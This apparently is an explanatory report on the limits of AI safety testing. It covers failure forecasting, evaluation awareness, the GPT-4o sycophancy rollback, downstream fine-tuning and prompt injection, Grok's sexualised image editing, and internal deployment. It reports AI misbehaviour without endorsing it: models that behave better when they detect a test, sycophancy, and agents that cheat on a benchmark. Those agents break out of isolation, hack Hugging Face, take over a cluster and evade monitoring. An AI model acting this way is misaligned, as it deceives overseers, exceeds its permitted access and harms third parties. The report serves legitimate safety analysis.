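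Jones and colleagues first measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt, either by running the prompt many times or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. They then keep only the ten highest values. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to plan for floods, shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, and convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p). If the assumption holds, plotting the scores against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are gives roughly a straight line. They extend this line to forecast elicitation probabilities for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

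Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the chance rises to 10⁻² for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who ran 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failure, but 100,000 prompts from users would probably include one that causes a failure about one time in ten.

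Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The method did better on multiple-choice questions that tested whether a model would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere, where the average error in the forecast probability was 0.05.

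The experiments also showed that when a deployment handles many prompts, at least one harmful answer can be very likely even if each prompt has only a tiny chance of producing one.

The method assumes that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues checked the method only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but a popular chatbot may receive billions of messages. They did not study attackers who change tactics after seeing how the model responds, or users who find new purposes for it.

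Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' prompts labeled as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050. Both sets were randomly split from the same collection, so the forecast failed even though the kind of prompt had not changed between test and use.

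Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons why this can happen. The line may bend beyond the range of the test, or users may send a rare kind of prompt that the test does not contain. No forecasting method can fix the second problem if common prompts carry little information about the rare kind. This may explain why Jones and colleagues did better. A model wrote all their prompts for a given substance from the same instruction, so those prompts probably resembled one another more than real people's do. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall on the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game about a secret password and a grid with traps, but nobody has shown that it works for a commercial chatbot.

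Another approach, described in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), is to alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for that change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This gives a good estimate from far fewer samples, but only for a prompt that somebody has already thought to try. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

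### People and conversations that tests leave out

A statistical bound on a failure rate applies only to the mix of conversations in the test, however large the test is. Suppose a chatbot fails in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations and one of every 1,000 conversations with a person in crisis. If one test conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, the overall failure rate in the test is about 11 in a million. On a companion app where one conversation in 20 involves a crisis, the same chatbot would fail about 60 times in a million.

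Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test for a mentally typical adult, partly because most testers are adults with technical jobs. A security researcher may recognise a manipulative message that a child would take for friendly conversation. One of their examples is a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. Their evidence is a collection of known incidents, selected after the harm occurred, so it cannot show how many of these harms tests designed for children or older people would have prevented. But the gap in coverage is real. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people and AI interact.

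Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking the developer's rules, a conversation with ten replies has a 0.1% chance of containing a bad one, and a conversation with 500 replies has a chance of nearly 5%. These figures assume that the safeguards work equally well throughout. But in August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but violate its safeguards many messages later, and a test that grades only the first reply would miss the violation.

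Once OpenAI had identified the weakness, it could test for it. By October 2025, OpenAI had built a set of long conversations based on real situations, and it estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in them. OpenAI designed and graded this test itself, but the result is still useful evidence because the company chose conversations in which failure was likely.

Some warning signs appear only across several conversations. A user might reveal violent intent on Monday and ask an innocent-looking practical question on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a remedy in which a separate model writes short, temporary notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm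 and by 52% in cases of harm to others. But the company gave no starting rates, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Even a test that includes the right people and conversations can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use.

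In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined whether six models with public weights can distinguish tests from real conversations. The researchers searched the numbers that each model computes internally while reading a prompt for a pattern that differs between the two. In every model, they found one that could distinguish a randomly chosen test question from a randomly chosen user message more than 70% of the time. Part of this may reflect style, since test questions seldom read like ordinary chat. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had recognised a test. A developer who reads only a model's answers could therefore easily miss its evaluation awareness.

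The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, described one of the more worrying results. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on recognising them, although the suppression could also have disrupted other things. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, published by Microsoft, also reports a significant effect on safety behaviour, which varied between models.

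However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports in its review of the evidence that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behaviour. These findings may be compatible, because Heidari and colleagues found almost no relationship between a prompt's internal pattern and whether the model wrote about being tested. Changing what a model writes may therefore not change what influences its behaviour, so studies of written remarks are only weak evidence that awareness is harmless.

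Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. More tests would not have solved this problem, because if a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, passing 10 million tests provides little more evidence than passing 10,000 of how it behaves with real users. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *Evaluation Awareness*, recommends giving outside evaluators better access to models and strengthening safeguards after release.

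### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, passed its tests but proved unacceptable within days of release. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

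OpenAI updates a model partly by having it answer prompts, rating the answers and adjusting the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

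OpenAI then reviewed the update as usual. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts without any users, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, which compares two versions given to different users, the few people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

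The expert testers, staff who talk to each new model to get a sense of how it behaves, were less comfortable. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but several said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and its favourable measurements, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting the results of automated tests and A/B tests ahead of the experts' judgment.

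The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a hasty switch could have caused new faults. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

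A larger A/B test would not have helped, because users tend to reward sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found a similar tendency among Claude's users. OpenAI used user approval both to train the model and to judge the result, so its tests could not reveal a fault that training for approval had helped create.

A modest test in which users propose bad ideas and ask for an opinion would have had a good chance of catching the sycophancy before release. OpenAI already discouraged sycophancy in its published guidelines for model behaviour, its staff had discussed the risk, and it had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made any of this part of the release process. Users noticed the fault quickly because almost anyone could see that the model was flattering them. A fault that slowly makes a small group of users more dependent would not be so obvious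 over a weekend.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, even when it could not measure them well. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, let volunteers try an update early. It had released this update with little notice because it expected the change to be subtle, so it promised to announce even minor updates and list their known limitations. OpenAI put at least some of this into practice, and by October 2025 it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

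### The case for testing anyway

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why the most capable models need regulation. One was the "deployment safety problem", the difficulty of reliably preventing people from misusing a model once it is in use. They proposed risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outsiders, and monitoring afterwards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues still considered the methods for anticipating misuse immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools someone connects to it and the product around it. They added that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

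Weidinger and colleagues argue that the earlier a developer finds a fault, the more ways there are to fix it and the less the fix costs. They want tests to track performance in real use, which means designing them around particular users and settings and comparing the results with what happens after release. For example, if monitoring showed that an AI's code worked but people often misunderstood it, the developer could start testing whether the code was easy to read.

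Tests do find some faults before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o (2024) describes how the model's voice mode occasionally began imitating the user's voice during testing. OpenAI restricted the model to approved voices and added a separate program to stop the conversation if the model used any other. The fault was rare, but strange enough that anyone who heard it would notice, and OpenAI could block it without knowing exactly what caused it.

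Tests can also help developers fix a model. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about problems such as psychosis and mania. The earlier version followed the company's guidelines in 27% of them and the newer one in 92%. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI turned failures from its staff's use of an unreleased model into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour when staff used it again. OpenAI was judging its own work, but Weidinger and colleagues recommend comparing tests with use in this way. The company still concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

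### What a clean result permits

A system that passes every test may still have a fault, though the passes limit how common that fault can be. How low the limit must be depends on the severity of the harm. In a billion conversations, a developer might accept 300,000 wrong restaurant opening times but not 300,000 replies that encourage suicide, and even one set of working instructions for a biological weapon could be too many.

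For dangers of that last kind, developers rely less on counting failures and more on testing what a model can do. If specialists remove a model's refusals, spend weeks trying to get help with a weapon and get nothing better than a textbook offers, ordinary users are unlikely to do better, however many of them there are. This argument doesn't require a huge sample, but it depends on the specialists' skill and effort, and it may no longer hold once someone retrains the model or connects it to new tools.

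For less severe faults, a clean test result can justify staged access. Suppose a small group of users holds 5 million conversations with a new model, and monitoring would catch only one failure in ten. If it catches none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ (0.1 × 5,000,000), or six in a million. At that rate, a billion conversations could include up to 6,000 failures, compared with up to 300,000 if the only evidence were 10,000 perfectly graded tests with no failures. The conversations would also come from real users, although early users may differ from later ones. Monitoring would help only if it were designed to detect the right fault. OpenAI also gave the GPT-4o update to a small group first, and released it because those users liked it.

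## How a model changes once others build on it

Staged access tests a model in the form its developer offers. But many people use models through products other firms have built on them, such as a bank's help desk or a program that summarises medical letters. The company that trained the model is the upstream developer, and a firm or person who adapts it or builds a product on it is a downstream developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year. By 2025 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted over 900,000, many of them apparently modified copies of others.

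### From model to product

Suppose a software firm wants to sell an AI assistant to letting agents, who manage rented homes for landlords. It pays a large developer for access to a model that runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can see the messages that pass through, as far as its contracts and privacy law allow. If the firm had instead downloaded a model with public weights, that model's developer would see nothing that happened afterwards.

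The firm first writes a system prompt, which tells the model to help tenants report repairs and never to discuss other tenants. The firm can rewrite this text in a minute, and one bad sentence affects every user at once. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), xAI said the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A system prompt does not alter a model's weights, so tests run without the prompt would have given the same results before and after the change.

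Next, the firm fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, here 5,000 courteous replies that letting agents once sent to tenants. This does alter the weights, so the upstream developer's safety tests were run on a slightly different model. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023), which Williams and colleagues cite, found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour. This happened both to downloadable models and to models available only through the developer's service. One plausible explanation is that examples in which the assistant always helps also teach it to refuse less. Upstream developers have worked on stronger safeguards since 2023, so the study is good evidence that the effect exists but poor evidence of its size in 2026 models. The firm could measure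 the effect by repeating the safety tests on its own version, but a letting agent is unlikely to ask for that.

If the firm fine-tunes the model through the upstream developer's service, the developer can inspect the training examples but may still miss harmful fine-tuning. Halawi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and neither inspecting the data nor screening inputs and outputs with software would have detected what they had done.

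Fine-tuning and similar techniques can also make a model more capable. Davidson and colleagues (2023) measured each gain by the increase in training compute that would have produced it. Most of the techniques they studied improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If a regulator reviewed only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would escape review. But a technique equivalent to a fivefold increase on a given benchmark would make it perform there like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶.

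The firm then connects its assistant to tenants' files and the letting agent's inbox, so the assistant can now reveal one tenant's debts to another. Strangers can also influence it, because a model receives its owner's instructions and an incoming email as the same kind of text and may follow instructions hidden in the email. Security specialists call this prompt injection. In 2025, red-teamers from Aim Labs used it to extract sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with people's email and documents, without the user's knowledge. This proves that a widely sold product had the weakness, but one success doesn't show how often such attacks work.

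Hidden instructions in an email could be a serious problem even if they rarely work, since an attacker can send the same message to 100,000 inboxes. The model's developer can train it to resist such instructions in general, but the firm building on it decides which inbox the model reads and which files it can open at the same time.

So far the assistant can only produce text. With tools, it can book a plumber or pay an invoice, and the same mistake does more harm. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that had remote access to its user's computer, made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. They warn about agents that have more access than their task requires and about tools whose descriptions contain hidden instructions. The firm chooses the tools, but other companies often supply them, and the upstream developer may know nothing about those companies.

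Errors can persist when an assistant stores them in memory. If the assistant wrongly notes that the tenant in flat 4 has agreed to leave in June, the note can affect every later conversation about that flat. An instruction planted in an email can also remain in memory after the email is gone. The firm usually controls the stored notes, and the upstream developer sees one only when the assistant includes it in a new request. A test that begins with an empty memory cannot reveal these faults.

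Finally, the firm lets the assistant act as an agent that reads a complaint, decides what is wrong, orders the repair and pays for it without asking anyone. If a temporary fault blocks access to the tenants' file, the agent might rely on an old address and have a plumber replace the boiler in the wrong flat. The upstream developer may have processed every message and still not know about the mistake.

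Ezell and colleagues explain incidents like this as chains of causes. Some causes come from how people built the system, such as its training or system prompt. Others come from its surroundings, such as an unavailable file or a malicious web page, and these can lead the agent to misread a situation or choose badly. To trace the chain, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and details of its tools. The letting firm has some of these and the upstream developer has others, while public incident databases usually have none. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that both kinds of developer keep these records and give them to investigators on request.

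Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of actual harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggest that this is partly because a link between a modification and an injury is hard to prove. News reports also rarely mention whether somebody had altered the model. Most of the evidence therefore shows which harms are possible rather than how often they occur.

### Grok's image editing on X

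A company can also do harm by adding a feature to its own widely used product. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could have Grok alter photographs of real people by typing a short request. Some used it to alter photographs of children to show them undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes being physically hurt, as Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Grok had an account on X, so people could make such an image and publish it there. UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*, which relays a Reuters report, links the images to a "spicy mode" for explicit content.

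AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those appeared to be women. In 2%, someone appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, and no model can reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture. Minimal attire is also not always sexual or unlawful.

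For a total, Vergnolle relies on the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that then spread on X. Like the percentages, this figure depends on judging ages from pictures. But even if it were five times too high, Grok would still have generated more than 4,000 such images.

X's representatives at first dismissed the criticism as media lies, and Musk answered some of it with laughing emojis. According to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) blocked people in January from using the separate Grok app to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. It later stopped people with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornographic images in the app. SpaceXAI could impose these restrictions because it runs Grok on its own computers,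 but they may have been incomplete. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In October 2026, Ofcom said it would now decide, on the evidence it had gathered, whether X had complied with the law. Before making any finding against X, Ofcom would issue a provisional view, to which the company could respond. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots, so its powers depended on which product a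 person had used to reach Grok.

The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission's investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had not produced a decision by early December. By then the Commission had fined only three companies under the act, including X, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. That week, an EU ban took effect on AI tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

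A tester reviewing the underlying model could easily have found the danger by giving it a photograph and asking it to undress the person shown. But xAI offered explicit images deliberately, and Vergnolle concludes that it had removed safeguards or never built them, so its own review might have changed nothing. She also reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

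The exposure came from X, where millions of people could alter a stranger's photograph and show the result to others on the same network. Only a review of the product, rather than of the model alone, could have assessed this. The Digital Services Act required X to assess such risks every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and in one X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a closely related system.

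British law also requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making a significant change, and Ofcom began investigating whether X had done so. In October 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of its Instagram Instants feature before launching it. This kind of duty applies when the danger changes, even if the model's weights stay the same.

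### Whether safety belongs to the model

Engineers usually assess a machine's safety under the conditions in which people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speeds and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this with research on the most capable AI models, which typically examines a model apart from any specific use.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider that research inherently limited. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, they argued that a model usually cannot determine whether a request will lead to harm, because that depends on information it doesn't have. A phishing email might tell an employee to open an attachment before a deadline, but so might an honest email. The phishing email is malicious because of its attachment, which the model is not given. If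 one such request in 10,000 came from a fraudster, a model that refused them all would turn away 9,999 honest users to stop one fraudster, who could write the email without it.

They apply the same reasoning to propaganda, since someone can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context later. They also apply it to biological weapons, because most of a terrorist's questions would concern ordinary biology, and the hardest steps are obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. This part of the argument describes the models of early 2024 and would weaken considerably if a model could guide an amateur through the laboratory work.

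Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong downstream, where attackers use what a model produces. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites stop phishing regardless of who wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also examine hundreds of requests from one account after the fact, which reveals much more than a single request does. Narayanan and Kapoor still want specialists to attack models, mainly to give defenders early warning of new abilities. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that discovers a misuse it cannot prevent would have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends the argument and treats AI as a tool that will spread through society gradually, as electricity did.

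Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions to their argument. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally put intimate images of adults made without their consent in the same category, but withdrew the example because a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. To block such images, it would have to refuse all nudity, a restriction they think is worthwhile and many developers impose. Their argument therefore does not excuse what happened with Grok. The limit on images of children belonged in the model, and a workable limit for adults could have been built into it too.

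Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. One way to decide where a measure belongs is to compare costs. Suppose a filter against instructions for making nerve agents costs an upstream developer $1 million. If 18,000 downstream firms each spent $1,000 on their own version instead, they would pay $18 million in total, and some of the filters would be poor. Hardly any of those firms' customers need such instructions, so refusing them everywhere does little damage, whereas refusing to write urgent emails would ruin the product.

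Downstream defences also shift burdens onto people who never chose to use AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Such defences can come too late. An email scanner stops a phishing message before anyone reads it, but a platform that deletes a fake nude image after a day cannot undo the victim's humiliation.

The argument about missing context applies less to AI agents. The letting agent's assistant reads the inbox, opens attachments and remembers earlier conversations, so it may have the facts that would expose a fraud. It can then judge better when to refuse than a chatbot that sees only one request, but the same access makes hidden instructions dangerous.

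### Whom to regulate

Upstream limits are of little use if a downstream developer can remove them. Williams and colleagues examine what governments could do about people who modify models, leaving aside those who use a model unchanged.

A government could regulate downstream developers directly, by making them register, test their modified models and report incidents. It could then act against whoever made a dangerous change. But it would have to supervise thousands of individuals and firms, many of them small, and the cost of complying could drive some out of business. A downstream developer may also be unable to find or repair a fault in a model whose workings it cannot examine.

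Alternatively, the government could make upstream developers responsible for anticipating modifications. They might have to test what fine-tuning does to their models, check who their customers are, restrict risky changes and cut off customers who make them. They might also have to leave a safety margin, so that a model stays within acceptable limits even if its abilities grow somewhat after release. Upstream developers are few and well funded, and several say they already do some of this. But they cannot foresee every modification, and fear of penalties might lead them to ban useful ones or monitor their customers too closely. Many of these measures are impractical once the weights are public.

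The lightest approach is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing negligence law applies. This avoids new regulation, but small firms may ignore guidance, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance as a minimum. They want any government regulation of upstream developers to cover foreseeable modifications. Before regulating downstream developers directly, they would look for evidence that modified models were causing harm, and they would regulate only the few who could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. This caution seems reasonable because there is so little evidence. But evidence will stay scarce unless incident reports record which model was involved and who had changed it.

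They also sketch a possible form of direct regulation. It would apply only to someone who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had another reason to think the change had created an unacceptable risk. A warning from the upstream developer would be one such reason, and using a large amount of computing power to make the change might be another. That person would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that new safeguards had made it so.

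The letting firm would almost certainly fall outside this scheme, as Williams and colleagues intend for ordinary businesses. But its 5,000 courteous replies could have weakened the model's refusals, as the 2023 study suggests, and the firm would have no reason to suspect it. Its best chance of finding out would be a warning from an upstream developer that had tested fine-tuned versions of its own model, which is a strong argument for placing the duty upstream. A firm that had downloaded the weights could not count on a warning, because the upstream developer might not know that the firm existed.

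## Harm from models that have not been released

Some researchers argue that the gravest dangers from AI arise while a model is still inside the company that trained it, before other firms can use it in products such as a letting agent's assistant. Until 2026, they based this argument mostly on what future models might do. That year, models from at least four developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

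### METR's argument

In January 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a company with a powerful model can endanger people who have never used it, merely by possessing the model or using it internally. Testing for consumer products is designed for a different risk. Carmakers crash cars and toy makers look for choking hazards before a sale because the customer is the person most at risk. The same approach would suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious customers or from very wide use.

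One danger is that someone steals a model's weights and runs it without the developer's safeguards. Testing the model before release does little to prevent this. A developer can end misuse by customers by closing public access, and misuse by staff by stopping internal use, but someone can still steal the weights as long as they exist.

Employees could also misuse a model for their own purposes. If they use it for months before the developer tests it for release, the test comes too late to prevent this. Finally, a model might act on goals that nobody intended. METR gives the examples of a model sabotaging research, copying its own weights to outside computers, and persuading or coercing people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training, before there is a finished model to test.

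Governments require strong security from researchers who study dangerous pathogens and from developers of nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results. METR points to these requirements and wants the same for AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) similarly notes that biological laboratories are not exempt just because they sell nothing to the public.

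The comparison works best for theft, because a thief needs to succeed only once to take either a virus or a model's weights. The thief can copy weights perfectly but needs expensive computers to run them, whereas a virus needs only people to infect. AI Frontiers describes a hacker who obtained details of OpenAI's model designs in 2023, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Both cases show weak security, but AI Frontiers does not report that anyone took the weights in either one.

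METR still considers tests before release necessary. It wants developers to add earlier tests, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast, before training a model, what it will be able to do. It also asks for better security, monitoring of internal use, protection for whistleblowers and published policies on how developers manage these risks. It argues for openness partly because a company that develops a dangerous model in secret imposes a risk on people who have no chance to object.

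### What a developer can do with an unreleased model

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment. An internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the public one, and staff can use it for the company's most valuable work, developing the next model.

Their April 2025 report focuses on two scenarios. In the first, a company automates its research with a model that is "scheming", meaning it secretly pursues goals its developer does not share. The model could gather computing resources and influence its successors while appearing to cooperate. In the second, the model does what the company asks, but it speeds up research so much that a few people gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions, and nobody outside notices in time.

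Competition makes both scenarios more plausible, because a company gains little by selling its rivals a tool that would help them catch up. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

Stix and colleagues compared AI with other dangerous technologies and found that biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides were the most similar to it in how quickly and widely harm can spread and how irreversible it can be. They recommend testing models for scheming before internal use, limiting which employees can use them and for what, and having a dedicated team and a board oversee that use. They also recommend that companies tell selected government agencies about their internal models and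 prepare emergency plans with those agencies. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little is publicly known about how companies use these models, so in 2025 their scenarios were forecasts based on reasoning, with few real cases to support them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

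During training in May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart and offline began leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who handled it did not see why the messages mattered. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests.

The agents then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for its internal messaging. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test material into a public dataset. An agent also took over part of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

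About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Those numbers come from an independent investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They examined events up to 13 July, so their investigation does not cover the following week, when agents also took control of an OpenAI research cluster.

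Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI, which for more than a week did not know that its models were attacking another company. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July over activity in the company's own network. Its staff connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

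OpenAI traces the attack to agents trying to cheat on a very difficult test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Others had doubts but carried on, and some abandoned their own tasks to gather access and credentials for the group. This is a case of METR's third danger, since the agents did serious things that no human had directed. But an agent that breaks into a company to find test answers is still very different from one that wants to escape its developer's control.

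OpenAI might have prevented the breach with software it already had. It used this software to monitor the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the company improved the software using what it had learned from the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also had several other warnings and failed to act on them.

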